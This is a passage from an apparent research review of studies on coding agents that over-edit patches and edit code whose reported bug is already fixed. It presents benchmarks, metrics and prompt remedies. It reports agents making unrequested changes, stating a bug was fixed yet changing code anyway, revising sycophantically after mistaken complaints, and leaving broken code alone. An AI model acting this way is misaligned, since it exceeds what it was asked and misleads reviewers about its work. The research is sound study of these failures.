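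One reply is to build a better base policy from changes that a project's maintainers have accepted. This could help, since the human fixes for the quickest tasks in SWE-bench Verified changed only five lines on average. The accepted changes would need some filtering, because they also include new features and large restructurings, and even the bug fixes often contain code that the tests do not require.

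Imitating small fixes can also make a model worse at repairing code. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to copy the exact reversals of planted bugs. It passed the tests on 93 percent of tasks with familiar types of bug, but on only 46 percent with unfamiliar types. A version trained to imitate the smallest of its own successful repairs passed about 78 percent of each group, although its edits were larger. Maintainers' changes are much more varied than planted bugs, so a model trained on those changes might handle unfamiliar bugs better, but Zhu and colleagues did not test that.

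Even a good imitation of the maintainers would give some probability to actions that none of them would take. A developer who used it as the base policy for a KL penalty would still need to limit rare, destructive actions separately, for example with a quantilizer's cap or by requiring a person to approve them.

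## How much coding agents over-edit

Three studies from the second half of 2026 seem to differ on how much coding agents over-edit. Zhu and colleagues found that over-editing was widespread among leading models, including some that usually repaired the bug. Luo, Keung and colleagues (*Refine After Generation*, 2026) found that the successful patches of a typical repair system changed more than twice as many lines as the developers' patches. Goel and colleagues also found that agents' patches were more than twice as long, but by their main measure agents left slightly less unneeded code than developers did.

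Much of the disagreement comes from the studies comparing the agent's patch with different things. Zhu's group used a known smallest repair, Luo's group used the developer's patch, and Goel's group used the agent's own patch with one piece removed.

### Repairs with a known answer

Zhu and colleagues planted one or two bugs in each of 400 Python functions averaging about ten lines each. The smallest repair for each function is to undo its planted bugs. Half of these repairs change a single token, and none affects more than two lines.

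The researchers ignored comments and formatting, and calculated each repair's excess edit distance:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken function, G is the known repair and M is the model's version. The function d is the edit distance between two versions, divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 0.01. If a model makes the same repair and adds 25 tokens of input checks, d(M, C) is 26/125, or about 0.21. The excess, d(M, C) − d(G, C), is then about 0.20. When the researchers asked only for a fix, the excess averaged 0.195 across 50 combinations of models and settings.

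A short edit can also make code harder to follow. The second measure, added cognitive complexity, gives points for branches and loops, with more points when they are nested inside each other, and subtracts the known repair's score from the model's. Both measures cover only repairs that passed the tests. These six results, from the same plain request, include the smallest and the largest excess among the 50 combinations:

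| Model | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 91% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 72% | 0.39 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5, with high reasoning | 71% | 0.44 | 3.83 |

Zhu and colleagues stress that a good pass rate can hide large edits, as with GPT-5.5, but in their results the models that passed most often also tended to edit least. All nine combinations that passed at least 87.5 percent of the time had an excess below 0.12, and all seven that passed less than 75 percent of the time had one above 0.26. This may be because a rewrite has more chances to break a short function than a one-token repair does.

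Reasoning before answering slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but GPT-5.5's excess stayed at 0.30 and its repairs became more complex. Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits. In one family of Qwen models, the excess rose from 0.108 with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 0.127 with 32 billion.

The type of bug mattered more. When the bug made a function take the wrong section of a list, models passed the tests 87 percent of the time but also had the largest excess, 0.35. That pass rate was the highest among the bug types the researchers highlight. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a one-token mistake can look like a sign of missing safety checks, so the model treats the surrounding code as faulty too.

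To check whether the measures match human judgement, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written them. The repair that most of them found easier to review had the smaller excess edit distance in 95 percent of cases, and the one that most found more faithful to the original had the smaller distance in 97 percent. Added complexity matched their preferences only about 70 percent of the time.

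A repair can have a high excess without containing unnecessary edits. One annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were valid repairs that fixed the bug in a different way, and four were unclear.

### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 sort the most oversized repairs into categories. It labelled all 530 passing repairs by five models with an excess of at least 0.5, and a repair could belong to several categories:

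| Type of over-editing | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding checks and fallbacks | 64% | Handling several new input formats when one condition was wrong |
| Rewriting how the function processes its data | 63% | Replacing a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changing outputs or side effects | 35% | Writing a log as one block of data instead of one record per line |
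| Adding features | 24% | Giving a plot new labels, a legend and a grid |
| Adding backup resources | 3% | Including a fixed word list in case the usual one is missing |

GPT-5.5 had written 213 of these repairs itself. Without them, the share with added checks falls to 53 percent and the share with rewritten data processing rises to 70 percent, so the mix depends partly on which model wrote the repairs. When five models independently labelled another sample, they agreed well on most categories but only moderately on changes to outputs and side effects, which are among the changes most likely to break other programs.

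### Counting the necessary lines

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai and colleagues, 2026) also uses planted bugs, but has language models write them and combines up to four in one program. Its main test set has 5,751 programs with single-line bugs. It scores models on precision, the share of edited lines that were necessary, and recall, the share of bugs fixed.

To score each bug separately, the benchmark takes the model's edits near that bug, puts them into a program where every other bug has its known repair, and runs the tests. It then searches for the smallest part of those edits that still works. A working repair can be up to two lines longer than the known one without lowering precision. If a model edits ten lines to fix a program's two bugs, and only one line per bug was needed, precision is 20 percent and recall is 100 percent.

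| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 81% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 84% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66% | 77% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45% | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 40% | 72% | 76% |

Chai and colleagues told every model to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests equally often, but well over half of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex edited were unnecessary, compared with 28 percent of Claude's. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had access to tests and their results, yet only about half of its edits were necessary. These scores make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers excluded 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly.

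DeepSeek's recall shows a weakness of the method. If a program passes all its tests, it has no bugs left that the tests can detect, so recall should be at least as high as the pass rate. DeepSeek's recall was eight points lower than its pass rate. Its rewrites often worked as a whole but failed when the benchmark inserted parts of them into the original program. The benchmark therefore undercounts the bugs that such rewrites fix, although the rewrites are indeed not local repairs.

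Without a known repair, researchers can compare the agent's patch with the developer's instead, or test which parts of it are necessary.

### Longer than the developer's patch

Luo and colleagues examined 28 repair systems from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025. For each solved task, they divided the number of lines the agent's patch inserted and deleted by the number for the developer's patch, then averaged these ratios for each system. The median system changed 122 percent more lines than the developers, touched 13 percent more files and added 44 percent more complexity, measured by the number of separate paths through the code.

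All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did. The smallest average increase was 18 percent, for Agentless, and the largest was 15,143 percent, for a system based on the model GLM 4.6. The average can get this high partly because it gives every task equal weight. Suppose an agent matches the developer's ten changed lines on nine tasks. On a tenth task, the developer changes one line, and the agent makes the same change but also leaves in a 150-line script. The average increase is then 1,500 percent, even though the agent added extra lines on only one task.

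Leftover scripts and new tests explain much of the extreme results. The system based on GLM 4.6 edited tests or scripts for reproducing the bug in 320 of its 341 successful patches. The four systems with increases above 1,000 percent were among the five with the most such patches. Those five also had the largest increases in complexity, so some of the added complexity may be in the tests and scripts too.

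Goel and colleagues separated tests from other changes in 7,660 successful runs, 6,728 of them on SWE-bench Verified. The runs came from 18 models, including some of the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to the 2.22 times that Luo's group found. Outside test files, the ratio was only 1.09. For code alone, without documentation, comments or configuration files, it was 0.86, so the median model changed less code than the developers did.

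SWE-bench stores developers' tests separately from their fixes, so the comparison of total length includes tests that agents wrote but not tests that developers wrote for the same issue. An agent can therefore look wasteful for writing tests, even though good developers write them too.

Goel and colleagues found that 61 percent of the extra edits on this benchmark were in tests, 21 percent in code, 13 percent in documentation, and 5 percent in comments or formatting. They counted every test edit as extra, including the many that were useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68 percent of them, compared with 46 percent for the older tests in the same files. A reviewer still has to read the new tests and may not want all of them, but added tests don't have the same risks as unrequested changes to a working program.

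### Removing one block at a time

Goel and colleagues also scored whether the code blocks in each patch were necessary, since agents could write less code than developers and still include code that nobody needs. On average, 11.3 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 13.6 percent in a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models included significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, included more.

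These averages understate the unneeded code in larger patches. Half of the developers' patches have only one code block, which always counts as necessary because removing it brings the bug back. Across all blocks, rather than averaged per patch, about 26 percent of the agents' blocks and 33 percent of the developers' were unneeded. Among patches with several blocks, the per-patch averages were about 25 percent for agents and 27 percent for developers.

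Agents wrote 83 percent of the unneeded code while making the fix and another 11 percent while revising it. Only 4 percent came from steps spent exploring the code or reproducing the bug, so little of it was left over from debugging. This fits the earlier experiment with planted bugs, where the models often built extra checks into the repair itself.

Models of similar ability also differed a lot in how much they over-edited. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81 percent of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude left 0.34. Across all 18 models, the share of unneeded code had almost no relation to the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified.

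Luo and colleagues found that the 12 systems with the highest resolve rates wrote patches that were on average 223 percent longer than the developers' patches, compared with 118 percent longer for the 12 systems with the lowest rates. They didn't separate tests from code in that comparison, so additional tests may explain part of the difference. Systems that revised their patches repeatedly also wrote much longer ones, but neither result shows that greater ability or more revision causes over-editing.

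### How the oracle changes the ranking

The necessity score uses tests as its oracle, so it can count wanted behaviour as unneeded when no test covers it. In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) found a related weakness in EDIT-Bench, a benchmark for edits requested in ordinary language. Of its test suites that ran little of the edited code, 59 percent would not have detected changes outside the part the user asked to change.

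CanItEdit, another benchmark they examined, counts changed lines as excess if the tests never run them. This catches some unneeded code but misses, for example, a debugging message that runs during a test, which the necessity score would count as unneeded.

Goel and colleagues tried to correct for missing tests with a stricter check. For each block that the tests did not require, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. The researchers ran these scripts on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. If the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they counted the block as necessary.

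Removing a block changed the program's behaviour in 89 percent of the 3,559 cases checked. In 36 percent, the block had produced the same behaviour as the developer's fix, so it did something useful that the tests didn't cover. In 45 percent, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, which suggests that the agent had made an unrequested change. Most of the remaining blocks had no effect that the scripts could detect.

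With the stricter oracle, agents did worse than developers. The researchers also tried a more inclusive rule, under which any change in behaviour makes a block necessary, and agents came out slightly ahead again:

| When a code block counts as necessary | Unneeded in agents' patches | Unneeded in developers' patches |
|---|---|---|
| A task test fails without it | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| A test fails, or the block matches the developer's behaviour | 7.5% | 3.0% |
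| A test fails, or the block changes any behaviour | 2.2% | 3.0% |

The stricter oracle favours developers, because a developer's patch always matches its own behaviour. If an agent adds a sensible check that the developer didn't think of, the check counts as unneeded, but it would count as necessary in the developer's patch. The most inclusive rule would count too many changes as necessary, including the changed log format in the earlier example, because that change affects what the program does.

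The evidence does not settle whether agents or developers leave more unneeded code on these tasks. It does show that a substantial part of the code agents add changes the program in ways that neither the tests nor the developer's fix required. Reviewers therefore cannot safely assume that this code does nothing and skip it.

Goel and colleagues had no human judgements of individual blocks, so as a partial check they looked at whether the blocks their test flagged as unneeded tended to lie outside the functions the developer had changed. Of the flagged blocks, 43 percent did, compared with 18 percent of all blocks. Block size predicted this no better than chance. The necessity score therefore seems to measure something that size does not, but most of the flagged blocks were still in functions the developer had also edited.

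### Longer tasks

DeepSWE is a set of 113 longer tasks, mostly building features, in five programming languages. Goel and colleagues found about six times as many blocks per patch on it as on SWE-bench Verified. Code made up 58 percent of the extra edits, so tests and documentation no longer accounted for most of them. On average, 20 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, about the same as the developers' 21 percent.

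Models that solved more of these tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation between resolve rate and necessity was −0.59, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68 percent of the tasks, and 27 percent of its code blocks were unneeded, while GPT-5.6 Terra solved 37 percent, with 16 percent unneeded. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 66 percent with only 18 percent unneeded, so a model can solve many tasks without leaving an unusual amount of unneeded code.

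One possible explanation is that stronger models handle more situations than the tests check. This would help them pass hidden tests on difficult tasks, but any code the tests don't cover would count as unneeded, even if it is useful. The researchers cannot confirm this because they did not apply the stricter oracle to DeepSWE.

Necessity scores are also hard to compare across benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, where developer patches are much larger, about half of the code blocks in those patches were not needed to pass the tests. For two OpenAI models on the same tasks, the share was about 40 percent. That is several times the models' share on SWE-bench Verified, but the developers' share rises by a similar factor, so the increase does not show that the models over-edit that much more on SWE-bench Pro.

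### One patch, four scores

The measures can differ widely on the same patch. In an invented example, a developer fixes a 100-token function by replacing one token on one line. An agent makes the same repair, but also adds a separate three-line input check with 25 tokens and a 15-line test. Researchers treat a replaced line as one deletion and one insertion when they count changed lines, but as one edit when they calculate precision.

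| Measure | Result for the patch | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines compared with the developer's | 900% more, or 150% more without the test | Whether the extra lines are useful |
| Excess edit distance | 0.20 | Whether a different repair is equally good |
| Precision | 25% | Whether a rewrite works as a whole |
| Necessity, using the task's tests | 50% | Whether untested behaviour is wanted, and how long each block is |

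The agent did the same thing in every row. The 900 percent comes mainly from the test, which the other three measures leave out. Necessity is higher than precision because it counts the repair and the input check as one block each, regardless of length. If the check had been 30 lines long, necessity would still be 50 percent, while precision would fall to about 3 percent.

If the check were directly next to the repair, the two would form one block and the whole patch would score 100 percent for necessity. Excess edit distance would hardly change, since it counts tokens wherever they are in the function.

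For a repair with a known answer, excess edit distance is probably the better guide to what a reviewer has to read, and it has the best support from human judgements. In a large repository, necessity is more informative than total length because the agent's fix doesn't have to match the developer's, though it is still useful to report the amount of code as well.

### What maintainers would merge

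The measures so far do not show whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. Most of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They did not know who or what had written any of the patches.

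The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human patches, so their decisions varied or their standards had changed. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50 percent. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the scores from automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

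Maintainers could reject a patch for not properly fixing the issue, breaking other code, or having poor code quality. Poor quality includes verbosity as well as ignoring the project's style. METR does not report how often maintainers rejected patches for verbosity alone, so its result does not show how many patches were over-edited.

The maintainers also ignored the projects' test requirements, and METR removed stray debugging files before the review. The tests and scripts that made many patches look so long in Luo's study therefore cannot be the main reason for the rejections. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models and had the largest excess edits in the planted-bug experiment. This is consistent with maintainers objecting to unnecessary code, but GPT-5 may also have had other style problems.

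The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Each model had one attempt without feedback, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their work. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, so the rejection rate reflects first drafts by older models rather than a lasting limit on what agents can do.

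## Recognising when no change is needed

Sometimes the smallest sufficient fix is no change at all, for example because a colleague has already repaired the bug or the user who reported it was mistaken. The right response is then abstention, which means deliberately making no change.

SWE-bench Verified cannot test whether an agent recognises that no change is needed, because every task starts with failing tests and an empty patch always scores zero. In real maintenance, some bug reports need no change. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which duplicates made up as much as 49 percent of bug reports. Once someone has fixed a bug, its remaining duplicates describe a problem that no longer exists.

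### FixedBench

Gloaguen and colleagues built their benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 random tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They applied the developer's fix to the code before giving the agent the original bug report. The agent could add tests or edit comments and documentation without penalty, but any other change to the code counted as a failure.

In their main experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues tested how agents handle a bug that has already been fixed. They used five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. The agents could easily find out that the bug was gone, because they could run the code and the fix was the latest entry in the repository's history. They still made needless code changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases. The researchers call this action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right.

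*Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini did best, leaving the code alone in roughly 60 to 67 percent of tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 36.5 percent. The harness may matter too, since GPT-5.3 Codex left the code alone in only 57.6 percent of tasks in an additional test with an open-source harness.

An earlier pilot by ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich research group behind the benchmark, included tasks from less popular projects. No model did significantly better than 50 percent. In one run, GLM-5 found that an earlier change had already fixed the reported bug, then changed unrelated code to fix a bug that did not exist.

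### Permission to do nothing

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four prompts, the instructions an agent receives with its task. The table gives the share of tasks in which two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
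| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or change nothing if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Explicitly allowing the agent to do nothing consistently helped. Asking it to reproduce the bug made no real difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. In the pilot, GPT-5.4 mini improved slightly with a similar instruction, from 24 to 30 percent, and reached 77 percent when the prompt also allowed it to do nothing.

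The records of Sonnet's runs suggest why. The researchers had GPT-5.4 label what the agent did in each run:

| Prompt | Reproduced the bug or tried to before editing | Stated that the bug was already fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 42.5% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce, then fix | 70.0% | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce, then fix or change nothing | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% |

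The instruction to reproduce the bug helped Sonnet discover that the bug was gone, but did not reduce the number of needless edits. In at least 14 percent of runs with that prompt, Sonnet stated that the bug was fixed and changed the code anyway. This may be partly because the prompt included an instruction to fix the issue after reproducing it, but none for the case where nothing was wrong. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.4 assigned the labels and made errors. When the researchers checked 50 runs by hand, about a fifth of its labels were wrong, and it had missed a quarter of the labels a person assigned.

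When Sonnet was given only the bug report, its more common problem was failing to notice that the bug had already been fixed. It made needless edits in 70 of the 200 tasks and acknowledged that the bug was gone in only about a quarter of those 70. It had checked the repository's history in 31 percent of the 70, compared with 64 percent of the runs in which it made no edits. Most of the needless patches fixed something other than the reported issue, and nearly half included edits that didn't affect the program's behaviour.

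More evidence that the bug was already fixed helped, but less than permission to change nothing. When the repository already contained a test showing that the bug was fixed, the rate at which agents correctly left the code alone rose to 72.7 percent for Sonnet and 70.0 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. When the researchers removed the history and left the agent to install the required software itself, the rates fell to 50.0 and 52.5 percent. Even then, this permission raised them to 72.9 and 85.0 percent.

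This permission did not make the agents give up on ordinary bugs. On the original tasks, where nobody had attempted a fix, Sonnet resolved 72.5 percent with the fourth prompt and 72.0 percent with the bug report alone. GPT-5.4 mini resolved 65.5 percent with the fourth prompt and 60.8 percent with the bug report alone.

### When the earlier fix was wrong

The same prompt did cause trouble when the code already contained a failed attempt to fix the bug. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 such tasks by applying patches from a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, that did not pass the tests. The agent still had to change the code, and the researchers call failing to do so over-abstention.

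| Model and prompt | Left correct code alone | Left broken code alone | Repaired the broken code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with permission to do nothing | 80.5% | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with permission to do nothing | 88.5% | 93.6% | 2.9% |

In every row, the model left broken code alone at least as often as correct code. The two groups of tasks are not directly comparable, because the second contains only bugs that GPT-5 nano had failed to fix, which are probably harder. But difficulty does not explain the whole result, because the failed patch made both models much less likely to succeed. Without it, Sonnet repaired 27.3 percent of these bugs and GPT-5.4 mini repaired 24.4 percent.

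An agent that never changed anything would average 50 percent, because it would be right about every fixed bug and wrong about every partly fixed one. Even if every edit to the partly fixed code counts as right, Sonnet averaged 47 percent with the bug report alone and 50 percent with permission to do nothing, and GPT-5.4 mini averaged 42 and 47 percent. The permission therefore mainly made the models more reluctant to edit and did little to help them tell a good fix from a bad one. This may be because both repositories contain a recent patch that appears to address the report.

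Whether the prompt is worth using depends partly on how many bug reports are stale and how many describe a partly fixed bug. With Sonnet, the prompt prevented about 16 needless edits per 100 fixed bugs, but it also led the agent to skip a needed edit in about 11 more cases per 100 partly fixed bugs. Few of those skipped edits would have worked, since successful repairs fell by only about three per 100, which is within the margin of error. The greater danger may be that the agent reports a partly fixed bug as gone and somebody closes the issue.

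An agent can also decline a bug because it would probably fail to fix it. *Abstain and Validate* (2025), for example, has a model predict whether a repair agent will succeed. "Abstention" in this sense does not mean that no change is needed, so the issue should stay open for someone else.

### Why agents edit correct code

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that action bias comes from reinforcement learning, because most training tasks require a change. ETH SRI argues that training has rewarded models for producing patches, but not for concluding that none was needed. This is an inference, since the researchers did not train a model on a different mix of tasks to see whether it would behave differently.

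Published training methods are consistent with the explanation. *Change2Task* (2026) describes a way to turn past code changes into new tasks by undoing a fix. The method keeps a task only if the tests pass on the healthy code, fail when the fix is removed, and pass again when it is restored, so every task requires a change. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends test results as the main reward for resolving issues. If an agent is trained with that reward on tasks that all require a change, an empty patch earns nothing, so the agent becomes less likely to leave code unchanged.

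Some training tasks do resemble the partly fixed bugs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a method in which some tasks start from an earlier failed attempt. This could teach an agent not to trust a wrong fix, but the correct answer is still never an empty patch.

In the FixedBench experiments, instructions had a large effect on the behaviour, while extra reasoning had a small effect at most. GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstention rose from 61.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 65.8 percent at extra high, with a margin of error of about seven points. The main experiment also used the extra-high setting but got 60.5 percent. That 5.3-point difference between two results at the same setting is larger than the 4.3-point rise from low to extra high.

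Another possible cause is that agents defer to the user's claim that there is a bug. In the pilot, the models that abstained more often were those that more readily objected to nonsensical requests in a separate benchmark, not those that were better at coding. Training on tasks that always need a patch could encourage this deference, so the two explanations are compatible. Separating them would require training otherwise identical models on different mixes of tasks.

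### Results from other groups and newer models

A smaller experiment found the same tendency. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models ten tasks whose bugs were already fixed and ran each task five times. The models edited the correct code in 60 to 90 percent of runs, though these rates are rough because there were only ten tasks.

Results were worse in *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark that included newer models and applied a stricter rule. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, received reports of bugs that were not present, and the agent had to submit an empty patch and explain that the bug was absent. Agents did both in only 10.7 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Yet in 66 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the model, the agent had already run code that Chen and colleagues counted as sufficient evidence that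 the bug was absent.

These scores are not directly comparable with those from FixedBench, where an agent that leaves the code alone without explanation still passes. Some runs also failed because the agent reached the step limit, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in more than half of its runs. Giving the agents a tool for asking a person for help barely changed the result, which was 11.5 percent with the tool. However, the instructions recommended the tool for problems with the computing environment, not for cases where the bug was absent, so this did not test explicit permission to do nothing.

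Agents also make needless changes when a user wrongly complains about finished work. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested a remedy on Gemini models up to 4.0 Argon. Before reading the user's reply, the agent writes down its main claims about the code, the checks that support them, and its confidence in each claim. If a vague complaint concerns a claim with high confidence, the agent leaves the code unchanged and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent tests that case before deciding whether to change the code.

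In coding sessions with four models, this reduced the rate of needless edits after mistaken complaints from 56–80 percent to 23–50 percent. Simple rules to stand firm had a drawback similar to that of the FixedBench prompt. Under these rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the code unchanged after 54 to 70 percent of valid bug reports on unfinished work. With the written record, the agent attempted a fix for all 11 valid reports, a very small sample.

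In a separate test on reports and calculations, writing the record after reading the complaint, rather than before, achieved less than a quarter of the improvement. This limits how much the method could help with old bug reports, because an agent that has just opened one has no earlier checks to record and still has to find out whether the bug exists.

Checking whether an issue is valid could be a separate job, given to an agent that does not have to produce a patch to succeed. *IssueLighter* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether an issue is valid and gives its reasons, based partly on a study of 257 invalid reports from three open-source projects.

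### Mixing tasks that need a change with tasks that do not

A benchmark of only already-fixed bugs would give a perfect score to an agent that did nothing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing tasks in pairs. Its 263 pairs cover general work with software tools, such as managing files and booking travel. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent.

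Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. Gemini was right on 90.5 percent of the tasks that required action and 65.4 percent of those that required restraint. Claude was more balanced, with 76.5 percent on action and 79.0 percent on restraint. FixedBench could use the same scoring by pairing a correct fix with a failed one for the same bug.

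Developers could also try training agents on such pairs. For code repair, Gloaguen and colleagues leave open how to reduce action bias without increasing over-abstention. A training set with fixed bugs but no partly fixed ones could increase over-abstention, because an agent might learn to stop whenever it saw a recent patch.

If training included tasks where the bug was already fixed but the reward still depended only on tests, an empty patch and a needless but harmless edit would both pass. Training would no longer penalise the agent for changing nothing on those tasks, but it would favour that choice only if the reward also penalised needless edits.

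## Asking for smaller changes and trimming finished patches

Developers who use an agent usually cannot retrain its model, but they can change its instructions or shorten the patches it submits. A new instruction takes almost no effort to try. Trimming adds work after each task, and it can remove code that the program needs.

### One clause in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested such an instruction on their 400 functions with planted bugs. They added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the ordinary prompt, which asked the model to fix and complete the function. This clause cut the average excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and the added complexity by 27 percent. Excess edit distance fell in all 50 combinations of models and settings.

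The average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7 percent, so asking for smaller edits did not lead to fewer correct repairs. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, excess fell from 0.39 to 0.23 and the pass rate rose from 72 to 81 percent.

The clause nearly halved the excess of GPT-5.5 with reasoning, from 0.30 to 0.16, but that was still more than twice the 0.07 that Claude Opus 4.7 had without the clause.

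The researchers also tried other wordings on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B:

| Instruction | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Write the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

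The pass rates differ by no more than nine tasks out of 400, so they are a poor basis for choosing between the wordings. The three-line limit produced the smallest edits, but no bug in this benchmark requires changing more than two lines. In SWE-bench Verified, where the human fix for a typical task changes 5 to 14 lines, the same limit would rule out many correct repairs.

Requiring a model to list its changes can also shrink them. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) tested this on Terraform files, which describe servers and networks so that a program can create them. When the prompt required a structured list of changes, the median repair changed lines equal to 7 to 9 percent of the file's length, compared with 16 to 48 percent for a plain prompt. But these repairs scored only 32 to 42 percent for correctness, while repairs made with feedback from a verification tool scored 68 to 92 percent and were slightly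 larger. Combining the structured list with the feedback might give repairs that are both small and correct, but the study did not test this.

### Why the instruction may do less in a repository

Luo and colleagues concluded that such prompts barely affect patch size. Among their 28 repair systems, those explicitly told to keep changes small wrote patches that were on average 209 percent longer than the developers'. Patches from systems without any such instruction were 191 percent longer, and patches from those with only implicit guidance were 50 percent longer.

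The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code | One function of about ten lines | A whole repository |
| Way of working | A single answer | Often a long run with many edits and tests |
| Comparison | The same model with and without the clause | Different systems that had or lacked an instruction |
| Measure | Excess tokens in the function, without comments | All added and deleted lines, including tests and scripts |

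The most important difference is that Luo and colleagues compared systems that also varied in their models, tools and methods, so the results do not show what would happen if someone added the instruction to one of them. Some developers may have added it because their system's patches were too long. Luo and colleagues describe the result as an association.

Counting every line could also hide a real effect. Suppose a patch contains 20 lines of code and a 60-line test, and an instruction reduces the code to 12 lines. The code is 40 percent shorter, but the whole patch is only 10 percent shorter.

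The instruction may also be less effective in a repository. The models Zhu tested had to return the complete function, which makes it easy to rewrite everything. Agents usually replace selected passages in a file, so there may be less rewriting for the instruction to prevent. An instruction given at the start of a long run may also have less influence after the agent has read thousands of lines of code and test output.

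To settle this, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same repository tasks with and without the clause. Goel and colleagues planned an experiment with such prompts but did not run it. Meanwhile, the clause is easy enough to include, although the evidence that it works comes from short functions.

### Asking the agent to audit its own patch

An agent can also look for unneeded code after finishing a patch. In a self-audit, the model sees its complete patch, explains why the issue requires each block of changes, and removes any block it cannot justify. Goel and colleagues tried this with 17 models on 6,345 successful patches. Each audit used the model that had written the patch or a closely related one, and the model could not run any code.

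The models removed 1,238 code blocks, of which 813, or 65.7 percent, were unneeded (precision). They missed another 1,478 unneeded blocks, so they removed 35.5 percent of all unneeded blocks (recall). These figures use the stricter oracle, which takes the developer's fix into account.

In the audits, the models were better than chance at recognising what the issue asked for. Among blocks that the tests did not require, they removed 41 percent of those that changed something the developer had not, but only 15 percent of those that matched the developer's behaviour. Recall may have been low because extra code is easy to justify. A model that adds an input check because it seems prudent can give the same reason when asked to defend it.

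### Reverting code while the tests still pass

Pruning replaces the model's judgement with tests. The benchmark's own tests are not available when an agent works on a new issue, so Goel's group used the tests the agent had run and those already in the repository:

1. Run the agent's test command twice on the finished patch, and continue only if it passes both times.
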